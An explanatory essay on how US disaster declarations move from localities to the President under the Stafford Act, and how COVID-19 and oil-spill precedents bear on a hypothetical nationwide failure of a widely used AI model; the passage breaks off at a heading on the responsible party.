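# Disaster declarations that start locally, and AI incidents that have no location

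## How a disaster declaration travels from county to President

A disaster declaration is a public official's formal recognition that an event exceeds what government can handle by ordinary means. It makes additional powers and money available. In the United States, a mayor, a county board, a governor and the President can each make one, under different laws. Usually the town or county responds first, the state helps when the locality can no longer cope, and federal aid follows when the governor asks for it. Emergency managers call this the bottom-up model. The President declares emergencies and major disasters under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act (the Stafford Act). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises the President on each request and coordinates the aid.

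Congress wrote these laws with storms, floods and fires in mind, but artificial intelligence (AI) could produce a different kind of emergency. Suppose a company sends out a faulty update to an AI model that hospitals, benefit offices and 911 centers all use. Their services could fail in every state on the same morning without damage to any building. This would be a non-geographic incident, meaning one whose harm nobody could draw as an area on a map. Responding to it would involve two separate jobs. One is to stop the source, by withdrawing the update or shutting the system down. The other, which emergency managers call consequence management, is to protect people and restore services in the meantime. The declaration system exists almost entirely for consequence management, and how far it could do that job for an incident with no location depends on the details of how it works.

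### From the town to the governor

Survivors, emergency crews and elected local officials are the first to deal with a disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023). The mayor, or someone the mayor appoints, leads the community's response, and many incidents never go beyond this stage. A town that needs more resources can turn to voluntary organizations such as the American Red Cross, and to neighboring governments with which it has a mutual aid agreement, a contract that sets the terms for lending people, equipment and supplies. In most states the mayor or county board can also declare a local emergency under state law. This alerts the state and usually loosens the rules on local spending and purchasing.

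A governor's declaration goes further. According to *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026), it allows emergency measures such as evacuation orders, fast procurement and bans on price gouging. It also releases state money, staff and equipment, and gives the state access to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, a mutual aid agreement among the fifty states, the District of Columbia and four territories. Finally, it puts the state's emergency plan into effect. By law, the governor must carry out that plan before asking the President for major disaster aid.

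The compact works because a disaster usually hits some states and spares others. A state with ice on its power lines can borrow crews from a state without ice, but the compact is much less useful if every member needs the same crews on the same day. That limit hardly matters in ordinary years. States manage many more floods, fires and tornadoes than the federal government helps with, often because local, state and regional resources are enough.

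The winter storm of late January 2026 took the usual course. These details come from *States reeling from winter storm encounter a smaller FEMA*, which the New Orleans public radio station WWNO carried at the end of that week. More than 300,000 households and businesses in Tennessee lost power at the peak. Mississippi received over 350 requests for supplies from forty counties. States used their National Guards to make deliveries. Louisiana's worst damage was in rural areas with few people to run an emergency response. Arkansas reported no immediate need for federal resources.

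### The governor's request

*The Declaration Process*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out FEMA's rules for the next steps. When the state's disaster chief judges that an incident may be too much for state and local government, the state asks FEMA's regional administrator for a joint preliminary damage assessment. The state must verify its own information first, because FEMA does not expect every incident to need help. A FEMA official then briefs a team with at least one federal and one state member on what to record, and the team surveys the damage. Afterward, FEMA and the state review the findings and settle any differences. The governor bases the request on the result, and FEMA uses it to document its advice to the President. If an incident is so clearly catastrophic that it doesn't need a field survey, FEMA can waive the assessment and the governor can send a shortened request.

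The governor sends the request as a letter to the President through the regional administrator. For a major disaster, the governor must find that the event is too severe for the state and its local governments to handle, and that federal help is necessary on top of what they, relief organizations and insurers can provide. The governor also confirms that the state plan is in operation, estimates the public and private damage, lists the resources the state has committed, specifies the federal aid needed, and certifies that state and local governments will pay their share. The chief executive of a tribal nation can make the same kind of request.

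FEMA then writes a recommendation, and the President decides. If a governor asks for a major disaster declaration, the President may grant it, issue the more limited emergency declaration instead, or refuse. If the governor asks for an emergency declaration, the President can only grant or refuse it. The governor can appeal a refusal once, within thirty days. The two declarations differ on nearly every practical point, as the table shows. It draws on the federal regulations, on WWNO's account of the January storm and, for loans and counseling, on the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023).

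| | Emergency declaration | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's deadline | 5 days after the need becomes apparent, and at most 30 days after the incident | 30 days after the incident |
| Main question for FEMA | Are all other resources and authorities inadequate? | How large are the costs and uninsured losses against the state's population and means? |
| Usual federal share | 75%, up to $5 million | 75%, rising to 90% for extraordinary costs |
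| Small Business Administration loans | As a rule, private nonprofits only | Homeowners, renters, businesses and nonprofits |
| Crisis counseling | No | Yes |

FEMA can extend both deadlines if the governor applies in time. Under the Stafford Act, the President can exceed the $5 million limit when the need continues, but must report to Congress. After the declaration, the governor and FEMA sign an agreement that sets the terms of the aid, and each side appoints a coordinating officer. With few exceptions, FEMA provides no money until both have signed.

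President Trump approved emergency declarations for twelve states in the January storm. FEMA announced 485,000 meals, 770,000 liters of water, 2,200 cots, 90 generators and 71 trucks with drivers for staging sites in seven states. It sent two teams of twenty to Tennessee to clear roads for power crews, and a management team to Louisiana to assess what else the state needed. Louisiana planned to ask for more, including full federal payment of its emergency costs for the first thirty days. Regulations allow FEMA to recommend up to 100% federal funding for emergency work in the initial days of a disaster. By 30 January the President had approved no major disaster declarations for the twelve states, so the longer-term programs remained closed, and he had approved no aid for individual households. This was not unusual so soon after a storm, since states normally compile damage figures first. But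 WWNO also reported that Arkansas, Missouri and Tennessee had waited weeks for approval after the tornadoes and floods of spring 2025, and that FEMA lost 2,446 employees, 9.5% of its workforce, between January and June of that year.

### What counts as a disaster

The Disaster Relief Act of 1974, the predecessor of the Stafford Act, defined "emergency" and "major disaster" in nearly the same way, each with a long list of hazards, from hurricanes to explosions, that ended with "or other catastrophe." President Carter relied on this broad wording to declare an emergency in August 1978 at Love Canal in New York, where chemical waste was seeping into homes built on an old industrial dump. In May 1980 he declared another in Florida for the Mariel boatlift, in which thousands of Cuban refugees arrived by sea.

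Both decisions were controversial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). At Senate hearings in 1981 and 1982, Lowell Dodge of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, called the law unclear and supported a bill to clarify it. The bill would have limited major disaster declarations to natural disasters and let the President declare an emergency for any type of catastrophe, a category Dodge understood to include "social, economic, or other manmade phenomena or incidents."

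Congress passed something close to that design in 1988, and the definitions have not changed since. A major disaster is any natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane, earthquake, snowstorm or drought, or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion," that the President finds has caused damage severe enough to warrant the full range of aid. An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the President determines that states and localities need federal help to save lives, protect property, public health and safety, or avert a catastrophe. Unlike a major disaster, an emergency does not have to be a particular type of event, so its definition depends almost entirely on the President's judgment.

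"Natural" has been read broadly, since every state received a major disaster declaration for COVID-19. The definition is stricter for human-made events. The 1995 bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City qualified as a major disaster because it was an explosion. A mass shooting or gas attack that kills as many people may not qualify, and advocates of change have proposed adding terrorist attacks that involve neither fire nor explosion. In January 2016 President Obama declared an emergency over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, but FEMA turned down the governor's request for a major disaster declaration because the contamination did not fit the statutory terms. The definition of an emergency is broader, but FEMA can still refuse a request, as it did later that year when Florida sought an emergency declaration after the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando.

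A software failure cannot easily qualify as a major disaster, whatever it costs, unless it causes a fire, a flood or an explosion. The President can still declare it an emergency, which brings a smaller package of aid.

### The per capita indicator

An event that fits the definition of a major disaster still has to be big enough. For aid to governments FEMA divides the estimated cost of public assistance, federal and nonfederal together, by the population of the state. The rule it adopted in 1999 took $1 per resident as a sign that an event might warrant federal help, and FEMA adjusts the figure each year by the consumer price index. This is the per capita indicator, and the sum that a state's costs have to reach is

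state population × per capita indicator, and never less than $1 million.

The indicator was $1.11 in fiscal 2004, according to FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds*. The Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025* gives $1.89 for fiscal 2025, which WWNO still reported as current during the January storm. Since 1 October 2026 it has been $2.01, according to a summary of FEMA's latest notice in PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), an automated digest of federal notices. A state of five million people therefore reaches the indicator at about $10 million. The $1 million floor now has little effect, because at $2.01 it affects only jurisdictions with fewer than about 500,000 residents, and even Wyoming has more than that.

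Heavy damage in one place can justify aid even if the statewide figure is low, so FEMA uses a second indicator for counties, now $5.03 per resident. A county's total can be very small. For fiscal 2026, when the indicator was $4.86, Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Damage Thresholds by County FY2026* put Forest County, with 9,179 residents, at $44,609.94. These two indicators are sometimes confused with the much higher threshold for increasing the federal share of costs. Under FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026), the agency will recommend raising that share above 75% once federal spending reaches $189 per resident, or $945 million in the state of five million.

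Other factors can push the recommendation either way. FEMA subtracts the insurance that public bodies carried or should have carried, gives credit for precautions such as a statewide building code, looks at the state's other disasters in the past twelve months and asks whether another federal program would suit the need better. Aid to households has a separate test, based mainly on uninsured losses to homes and belongings and on the state's capacity to raise revenue. In that test, FEMA considers the number of people dead, injured or missing only as a supporting factor, when the main ones leave the case unclear. An attack that killed many people but damaged few buildings could therefore fall short of a major disaster on cost, a weakness the Congressional Research Service pointed out in its terrorism report. None of this binds the President, who can approve a request below the indicator or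 refuse one far above it.

Two refusals show how hard it can be to tell which test a request failed. On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded minutes after leaving New York and fell into the sea off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. New York asked for a major disaster declaration that December, and President Clinton refused. On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. About fifty of its 150 cars were involved, twenty of them carrying hazardous cargo. Some burned, and others spilled their loads into a ditch that drains toward the Ohio River. Ohio asked for a major disaster declaration in July, and President Biden refused.

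The 1988 change to the definition cannot by itself explain either decision, although Alaska was refused a declaration after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, and the mayor of Valdez blamed that refusal on the disaster being man-made. The statute covers fires and explosions whatever their cause, which includes a burning train and an airliner that blows up. The reasoning behind declaration decisions is not public record, as WWNO noted, so any explanation is a reconstruction. The most likely explanation is FEMA's other factors. A plane that falls into the ocean destroys hardly any public property. After a derailment on a private railroad, there is a company to pursue for the costs, and the Environmental Protection Agency was already working in East Palestine under its own powers. Both requests also came about five months after the event, when a governor needs an extension to apply at all and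 the bills for recovery count for more than rescue.

FEMA took part in both cases anyway. Clinton sent its director, James Lee Witt, to New York as his personal representative and then had the agency help the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, with briefings, translators and security for the victims' families. In East Palestine FEMA sent a management team, went door to door to check on residents and appointed a coordinator for the long-term recovery.

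### Quicker routes

A governor can ask for an emergency declaration when an incident only threatens to occur. Presidents issue these declarations before hurricanes so that evacuations and the protection of public buildings can begin before the storm lands. To make such a request, a governor needs a forecast good enough to show that trouble is coming and roughly where, which is rarely available for software failures.

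Military help can also come before any declaration. Within 48 hours of an incident, a governor can ask FEMA to have the Department of Defense clear wreckage and temporarily restore essential public services for up to ten days. The federal government pays at least 75% of the cost.

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 led Congress to address another cause of delay, which was that local and state officials had to specify what aid they wanted while their own offices were flooded. Once there is a declaration, the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 allows the President to send aid that nobody has specifically requested if it is necessary to save lives, prevent suffering or limit severe damage. He must notify the state and coordinate with it as far as practicable, but may not let that delay the supplies. The declaration itself still generally requires a governor's request. The exception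 is an emergency that is primarily a federal responsibility, which the President can declare unilaterally, as he did for COVID-19 in 2020.

### When there is no declaration

Federal agencies often respond without a Stafford declaration, either because nobody requested one or because the President refused. These events are usually called non-Stafford incidents. In an early example, heat and drought across twelve states killed more than a thousand people in the summer of 1980, and Missouri requested a major disaster declaration. President Carter refused, even though the hazard was natural, and no president has since approved a declaration for extreme heat. Carter still ordered FEMA to coordinate a federal response. An antipoverty agency paid for fans, utility bills and rides to cooling centers, and the Department of Agriculture helped farmers, all with money from existing programs.

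The National Response Framework, which FEMA first issued in 2008 and last revised in 2019, is always in effect and sets out who does what in any incident, declared or undeclared. It predicts that most incidents needing a coordinated national response will not receive a Stafford declaration. The framework groups federal help into emergency support functions, such as planning or hazardous materials, which agencies can activate with or without a declaration. The source of the money differs, because without a declaration agencies have to reimburse one another.

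Two presidential directives settle who is in charge. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which President George W. Bush issued in February 2003, makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents and gives four conditions, any one of which obliges the Secretary to coordinate the federal response:

- another federal agency, acting under its own authority, has asked for the Secretary's help;
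- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for federal assistance;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the President has told the Secretary to take charge.

Only one of the four conditions that trigger the Secretary's duty to coordinate depends on a request from state or local government. If a failure hit hospitals, banks and airports together, several agencies would probably be involved within hours, and the duty would begin without a request from any governor. However, the duty covers the federal government's own resources and does not provide grants to counties.

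The later directive addressed recurring confusion over who was in charge. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax went through the mail and killed five people. Under the federal plan of the time, the Justice Department, through the FBI, would manage the crisis, and FEMA would lead consequence management. On Capitol Hill, responders did not consciously follow the plan, and many did not know it could help them. The Capitol Police ran the first days without a command structure, until their board hired an outside consultant as incident commander. When Senator Barbara Mikulski asked at a hearing who was in charge of the decontamination, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the Office of Homeland Security led the overall effort and the first responder led at the site. After a single case of Ebola arrived in Dallas in September 2014, a congressman similarly objected that leadership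 seemed to shift between the White House and the health agencies.

Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), issued in November 2016, provides for a lead federal agency. The President names it or, if he does not, the responding agencies agree on one. The lead agency appoints a senior official who sets priorities, coordinates with states and companies, looks for gaps and speaks to the public. The agency can request FEMA's incident managers and pays for them. The directive creates no new powers, so the lead agency has only its existing authorities. The arrangement works best where one agency is clearly responsible for the problem, as the Environmental Protection Agency is for a chemical spill.

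Government has prepared once for a technical failure in many places at once. Before the year 2000, programmers feared that software which stored years as two digits would read "00" as 1900 and break down. President Clinton set up a council on the problem in February 1998, and its chairman, John Koskinen, warned the Senate of "multiple system failures occurring at roughly the same time and in different places." FEMA chaired the council's working group on emergency services. It checked whether 911 systems and fire departments were ready, helped states plan, and wrote a special supplement to the federal response plan. The Congressional Research Service found no request for a declaration connected with the Year 2000 problem. This precedent is limited because everyone knew the date of the failure years ahead and had time to repair the code.

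FEMA also has limited capacity for such work. It deployed eleven times to non-Stafford incidents in 2022 and 2023, and there were also 84 declared emergencies and major disasters in 2023 alone. On 1 June 2025, the first day of the hurricane season, 12% of its incident workforce was available and 710 declarations were still open. PPD-44 and the National Response Framework let FEMA cut back its help to other agencies when its statutory duties come first.

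### What the sequence takes for granted

The federal government may soon leave more disaster work to the states. The FEMA Review Council, which President Trump created to examine the agency, recommended in its final report on 7 May 2026 that states take on more of the preparation, response and recovery. A bill in Congress, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, differs in substance but also leans toward a larger state role. As of September 2026 neither had become law or policy. Either would at least indirectly affect when federal aid is triggered, because a governor has to find that an event exceeds the state's capability, and that finding gets harder to make as the federal government expects states to do more alone.

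The declaration process depends on a disaster having a location. Governors request aid for particular parts of a state, and FEMA designates the eligible areas and publishes them in the Federal Register. A governor who wants to add a county later has to support the request with verified assessments. FEMA can designate a whole state, but it still compares costs with the indicator of $2.01 per resident separately for each state. The 2020 census counted about 331 million people, so a failure that spread its costs evenly across the population could cost public bodies about $660 million without reaching the indicator in any state. A tenth of that sum in Wyoming alone would be more than fifty times the state's indicator.

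The process also assumes damage that a team can inspect. Emergency work such as overtime counts toward the cost, so an incident without physical damage may still have a countable cost. When FEMA weighs aid to households, it also considers whether hospitals, police, water or schools have been out of service, but in the regulation it invites states to report disruptions of more than 72 hours. A governor would have little to report there about an outage that caused harm but ended after a day and a half.

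The last assumption is that local responders have a job to do. The rules recommend that a damage team include someone from local government who knows the extent and location of the damage, and the governor's request depends on local efforts having been exhausted. This assumption only partly holds for an AI failure. A county can answer 911 calls with pen and paper, send nurses to a hospital that has lost its records and open an office for people whose benefits have stopped, but it cannot withdraw a model that runs on a company's servers. The governor's request doesn't give anyone new power to do so either, because a Stafford declaration adds money and coordination to federal agencies' existing authorities.

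## COVID-19 in 2020, an emergency declared for every state at once

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first Stafford Act emergency to cover the whole country. The United States documented its first case on 20 January 2020. On 13 March, 53 days later, President Trump declared an emergency for every state and territory and the District of Columbia without waiting for any governor to ask. Like a software failure, a virus damages no buildings and doesn't stop at a county line, so the pandemic is the best available test of how the declaration process handles an incident with no single location. The test is imperfect because the virus spread over months and federal health agencies already had legal powers to fight it.

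### Why no governor had to ask

Section 501(b) of the Stafford Act lets the President declare an emergency without a request when the response is primarily a federal responsibility. That depends on the subject of the emergency, not its size. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, the incident must involve an issue or hazard over which the Constitution or a federal law gives federal authorities "exclusive or preeminent responsibility and authority." Because preeminent responsibility is enough, states can also have a role, as long as the federal role comes first.

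Before 2020, presidents had used this power when an incident involved federal property. The primer gives two examples, the 1995 bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. In both cases the aid went to particular places. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance for Public Health Incidents* (2021), the only Stafford Act declarations for an infectious disease before COVID-19 were the emergencies President Clinton declared in New York and New Jersey in October and November 2000 over West Nile virus. FEMA reimbursed the two states for mosquito control.

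Trump explained his use of section 501(b) in a letter to the heads of FEMA and three departments. "Only the Federal Government can provide the necessary coordination" for a pandemic of this size, he wrote. He said the virus had come from abroad, so it involved federal authority over foreign relations and over interstate and foreign commerce. He cited the statute that lets the health department and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention act to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines, and he added that the federal government is responsible for the borders. He also noted that 32 states had already declared emergencies.

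The strongest of these reasons are the disease statute and the control of the borders, which come closest to the wording of the law because they give federal agencies specific powers over the hazard itself. Size alone can't satisfy the test, since governors still make the requests when a hurricane hits six states. An effect on interstate commerce can't be enough either, since nearly every large accident has one.

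*Stafford Act Declarations for COVID-19 FAQ* (Webster, Lee and Painter, 2020) explains that the declaration made only one kind of aid available. FEMA could support "emergency protective measures," meaning urgent work to protect life, health and safety, mostly by reimbursing governments and certain nonprofits. Trump's letter further limited this aid to measures that no other federal statute authorized.

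### The other federal declarations

Most of the legal flexibility that hospitals and businesses received in 2020 came from other laws. *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021) describes four statutes under which federal officials made declarations that winter and spring. The table lists them, with the Stafford Act in two rows because the President used it in two ways.

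| Law and date in 2020 | Who declared | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act, 31 January | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Waivers of some of the department's rules, including for its grantees, for 90 days at a time |
| National Emergencies Act, 13 March | President | Waivers of Medicare, Medicaid and health privacy rules; later, powers such as calling up military reservists |
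| Stafford Act, section 501(b), 13 March | President, without a request | Federal aid for emergency protective measures |
| Small Business Act, from 16 March | Small Business Administration | Loans to businesses that had lost income |
| Stafford Act, section 401, from March | President, on each governor's request | The same protective measures, and in most states crisis counseling |

The Medicare and Medicaid waivers needed two declarations in effect at once, one by the health secretary and one by the President under either the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act. The secretary could then let hospitals and doctors be paid without penalty even if they had failed, in good faith, to meet a program's usual requirements. A hospital working from paper because its software had failed might want the same protection. The secretary's power to declare an emergency could plausibly cover such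 a failure, because it extends beyond diseases and disorders to any public health emergency that "otherwise exists," and the statute lists outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks only as examples.

The National Emergencies Act doesn't define a national emergency. A declaration under it lets the President use powers in other statutes, and he has to name the ones he intends to use. Trump named the health waivers on 13 March and seven more powers over the next five weeks. Four of the seven concerned Coast Guard staffing. The others let the government call up reservists, postpone certain customs payments and pay Department of Veterans Affairs contractors in advance.

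The Small Business Administration's loans addressed economic injury, so a business could seek one without physical damage. The agency offered them in response to states that had asked for help for their small businesses. An AI failure would cause many losses of this kind.

### The governors' requests

A major disaster declaration always requires a request, so Trump's letter ended by encouraging governors and tribal leaders to apply and promising to consider their requests quickly. Within weeks he had declared major disasters in all fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories. He also approved a declaration for the Seminole Tribe of Florida, and President Biden later approved declarations for the Navajo Nation and the Poarch Band of Creek Indians, bringing the total to 59. FEMA told Congress that it was also working directly with 86 tribal governments.

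Every major disaster declaration covered emergency protective measures, and most covered crisis counseling. On 8 August 2020, Trump allowed FEMA to spend up to $44 billion from its disaster fund on extra payments to people receiving unemployment insurance, an unprecedented use of the money. Congress later authorized help with funeral costs. By the end of 2021, FEMA had spent about $90 billion from the fund on the pandemic, according to *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022).

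The states' usual 25% share of the costs was a problem from the beginning. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2020) wrote to Trump on 24 March that it threatened both the public health response and the states' finances. The share rests on the idea that a disaster hurts one part of a state's economy while the rest keeps paying taxes, but the national shutdown left little of the economy unharmed. Trump generally kept the 25% share. Biden abolished it for eligible work in January 2021, and the federal government eventually covered those costs in full back to January 2020.

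The COVID-19 response kept the outward form of the bottom-up model, but the order of events changed. *Coordinating the Federal Response*, a Department of Homeland Security web page, still described the approach as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported." Normally a governor gathers evidence to persuade the President that the state can't cope. In March 2020 the President announced that the pandemic might justify a major disaster declaration in any state, and the governors applied afterward.

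### Fitting a virus to "natural catastrophe"

The Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster lists natural catastrophes from hurricanes to droughts and does not mention disease. But the word "including" introduces the list, so a catastrophe that isn't on it can still count. The definition also requires "damage" of sufficient severity, but it later refers to aid for the resulting "damage, loss, hardship, or suffering," and a pandemic causes plenty of hardship and suffering. Trump's letter made none of these arguments. He and later Biden treated the pandemic as a major disaster, which no president had done before for an infectious disease.

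FEMA's procedures fitted COVID-19 less easily than the definition did. When FEMA advises on a state's request, it normally weighs the value of structural damage, and a virus causes none. FEMA also has to say which areas are eligible and set an "incident period," the dates between which costs must arise. Lee and colleagues point out that neither is obvious for an outbreak, which develops slowly and spreads widely. Using the Act in 2020 also depended on how two presidents read it, and a future administration could read it more narrowly and refuse to use it.

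A major disaster declaration can bring hazard mitigation grants, which pay for projects that reduce damage in future disasters, such as buying out houses that flood repeatedly. Although the pandemic caused no physical damage, FEMA offered each recipient grants equal to 4% of its pandemic aid. The total was $3.46 billion, more than in any previous year, and states could spend it on protection against floods or fires.

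### When every state needs the same supplies

In a hurricane, FEMA moves goods into the affected area from places that have enough. In the spring of 2020, hospitals across the country were short of masks, gowns and ventilators at the same time. Governors complained that they were bidding against one another, and sometimes against FEMA, for the same shipments.

FEMA responded by buying and allocating supplies itself. By 31 May 2020, it had committed about $1.6 billion to pandemic contracts, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency. Of that, $1.4 billion, or 86%, was for goods such as surgical gowns and N95 masks. Through Project Air Bridge, FEMA also flew protective equipment that private companies had bought abroad to American airports. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry in a national emergency, to put federal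 orders ahead of others, restrict exports, and seize supplies from hoarders and distribute them. An agreement with medical distributors let them share data on prices and stocks. Lee and colleagues report that the use of the act sometimes fell short of expectations and that governors were among those who raised concerns.

States could offer each other much less mutual aid, because few could spare what the others needed, and a governor who lent ventilators in April might need them back in May. Some lending remained possible because outbreaks peaked at different times. GAO's contract figures cover federal purchases, not lending between states, but they show that FEMA bought large quantities of the basic goods that states and hospitals would normally have bought for themselves. Governors could also use their own National Guard troops at federal expense in hospitals, testing sites and food distribution,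 which added staff without taking them from another state's response.

In a May 2020 report, GAO counted more than $52 billion in preparedness grants from the Department of Homeland Security to states and localities between fiscal 2002 and 2019. It also concluded that FEMA had not fully identified the gaps in the country's emergency capabilities or decided what to do about them. FEMA had never led a large national exercise on a pandemic, although the health department ran one in 2019. After the first year of the pandemic, GAO found that the country had no defined set of capabilities for a nationwide biological incident. States are unlikely to be better prepared for a new technology than they were for a hazard that scientists had studied for a century.

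### Who was in charge

Federal plans expected the Department of Health and Human Services to lead the response to a pandemic. The arrangement changed four times within two months, as the account by Lee and colleagues shows:

- On 29 January Trump created a White House task force under the health secretary, Alex Azar.
- On 26 February he put Vice President Pence in charge of the whole federal response, while Azar remained the task force's chairman.
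- On 13 March he told FEMA to coordinate Stafford Act aid under the health department's overall lead.
- On 19 March FEMA became the lead federal agency, with the health department continuing to lead the medical side.

FEMA had little time to prepare. On 4 March it reported that it was getting more than fifty teams ready to support states but was not preparing for a Stafford Act declaration. It declined a House subcommittee's invitation to testify about the federal response, saying it had little to contribute, but two weeks later it was running that response.

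In a review of its work through September 2020, FEMA (2021) acknowledged that its 2018 pandemic plan had not foreseen that FEMA would lead or manage medical supplies for the states. Some of its ten regions had no pandemic plan, and others had plans that ignored what particular states could do. The health department moved eight task forces, on subjects such as testing and supply chains, into FEMA's national coordination center. They didn't match the center's own structure, so the two sets of teams worked in parallel. The center stayed at its highest level of activation for 426 days, longer than ever before.

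Observers disagreed about how much harm FEMA's late takeover did. Representative Xochitl Torres Small, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, said that a delay of more than six weeks had "unquestionably" put FEMA at a disadvantage. California's emergency director, Mark Ghilarducci, also noted that FEMA took over late, but praised its responsiveness. In May and June the health department took back the remaining task forces, partly so that FEMA could prepare for hurricane season. GAO found the transfer of supply work unclear.

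PPD-44, the 2016 directive on lead agencies, was supposed to prevent such confusion, and a pandemic clearly belonged to the health department. Leadership still passed to another agency, probably because the most urgent work had shifted from medicine to logistics. In an AI failure, the most urgent need might shift within hours from engineers who understand the model to staff for hospitals and benefit offices.

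### Could a President do the same for an AI failure?

An AI incident could arguably meet section 501(b) for most of the reasons Trump gave. A widely used model runs in a company's data centers and serves customers in every state, so no governor can direct the response, and the service is plainly interstate commerce. The argument would be stronger if the failure disabled federal computers, because the federal government would have lost its own property, as it had in the Oklahoma City and Columbia cases. If a foreign government had sabotaged the model, federal authority over foreign relations would apply too. The Congressional Research Service also lists terrorist attacks among the circumstances in which the federal government takes the lead.

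One argument against a unilateral declaration for an AI incident is that states and localities are responsible for the services that would stop. They run 911 centers, public hospitals and many benefit offices, and they remain responsible for them when they buy software from a company in another state. Drugs, payment systems and car parts also cross state lines, so if interstate commerce were enough to justify a declaration, a President could bypass governors after almost any large product failure. Lee and colleagues describe the unilateral power as one for very rare incidents. Trump could also cite a statute that gives federal agencies power to stop the spread of disease, but Congress has passed no equivalent law that puts an agency in charge of AI models.

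An ordinary defect in a commercial model is therefore the weakest case for using section 501(b), and an attack on federal systems is the strongest. A President who wanted to use the power for an ordinary defect would probably still succeed, because he makes the determination himself. Governors who need money also have little reason to object, and in 2020 they responded to the emergency declaration by asking for more aid.

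A harder problem is that the legal test and the aid concern different jobs. The best reason to call an AI failure a federal matter is that only the federal government could deal with its source, the model and the company that operates it. But a declaration under section 501(b) pays for managing the consequences. This gap mattered less in 2020 because the health department had its own powers over the spread of the disease while FEMA supported the states.

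Even for consequence management, a declaration would provide limited help. FEMA's pandemic rules covered emergency medical care, food distribution, overtime and temporary staff, and an outage that threatened lives would create similar costs. But the program reimburses only governments and certain nonprofits, so a for-profit hospital that hired extra nurses could not apply directly, although a public hospital could. A declaration could also come too late. The President can sign one in minutes, but in 2020 the decision came 53 days after the first known case, and an AI failure could do its damage and end before a similar debate started.

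A major disaster declaration for an AI failure would be much harder to justify. The pandemic declarations stretched the definition to include a hazard missing from the list and harm without physical damage. An AI failure would require both of these changes, and it would also have to count as a "natural" catastrophe. A virus is natural in an obvious sense, but a faulty software update is not, and the wording that excluded Flint's contaminated water would probably exclude the update too. A pathogen designed with the help of an AI system would be a closer call, since the epidemic itself could look much like that of 2020.

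Households would feel the difference between an emergency declaration and a major disaster declaration most. An emergency declaration can include some help for individuals, but according to the Congressional Research Service's primer, disaster unemployment assistance, legal services, case management and emergency food benefits come only with a major disaster declaration. People who had lost wages or food benefits because a computer system failed would need these programs.

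## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, led from the top with the company paying

Oil spills have their own response system in the United States. A federal officer directs the work without needing a governor's request, and the company that spilled the oil must clean it up and pay. Unlike the Stafford Act, the system covers both stopping the source and repairing the harm. Congress strengthened it after a tanker accident in Alaska in 1989, and its hardest test was a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

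### Alaska's request in 1989

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. At first officials followed the usual sequence. According to UPI's *Gov. Steve Cowper declared a disaster emergency and called* (1989), the mayor of Valdez appealed for state and federal money on 26 March, and Governor Steve Cowper declared a disaster emergency and asked President George H. W. Bush to declare a federal disaster. Cowper wanted the money to start the cleanup at once. He said Exxon was "going to have to foot the bill sooner or later," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weather Slows Alaskan Oil Cleanup Work*.

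The Congressional Research Service's *Potential Stafford Act Declarations for the Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2010) lists two requests for an emergency declaration, both dated 11 April, and reports that President Bush turned down both. The mayor of Valdez blamed the man-made cause, but that doesn't explain the refusals, because Congress had opened emergency declarations to any kind of event the year before. In 2009, a former FEMA attorney wrote that the Justice Department had opposed a declaration because it might hurt the government's case against Exxon. FEMA's eventual statement to the Senate, which he called garbled, amounted to saying that the President would not declare an emergency where another law offered compensation and better rights in court. This is one lawyer's memory after twenty years, but it fits Alaska's request better than the mayor's account does.

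During the Exxon Valdez spill, it was unclear who was in charge of the cleanup. In *Former Gov. Cowper on Exxon Valdez*, Cowper (2012) recalled that some passages of the federal spill laws put the state in charge, others the Coast Guard, and another Exxon, as the spiller. He wanted the Coast Guard to lead, but it hesitated because of the passage naming Exxon. When Bush's chief of staff offered to send FEMA to take over, Cowper refused. He was angriest with Alyeska, the company responsible for the cleanup, which he saw doing nothing on the first day. He suspected its lawyers had warned that any action would look like an admission of fault.

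On 28 March, Bush (1989) said in *Remarks and an Informal Exchange With Reporters* that Exxon was in charge "at this moment." But ten days later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on Federal Assistance for the Alaskan Oil Spill Cleanup* (1989), he made the Coast Guard's commandant personally responsible for overseeing the cleanup, offered military help, and promised a bill on liability and compensation. Bush also ordered a nationwide review of spill plans because the accident had shown they were inadequate.

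### The responsible party

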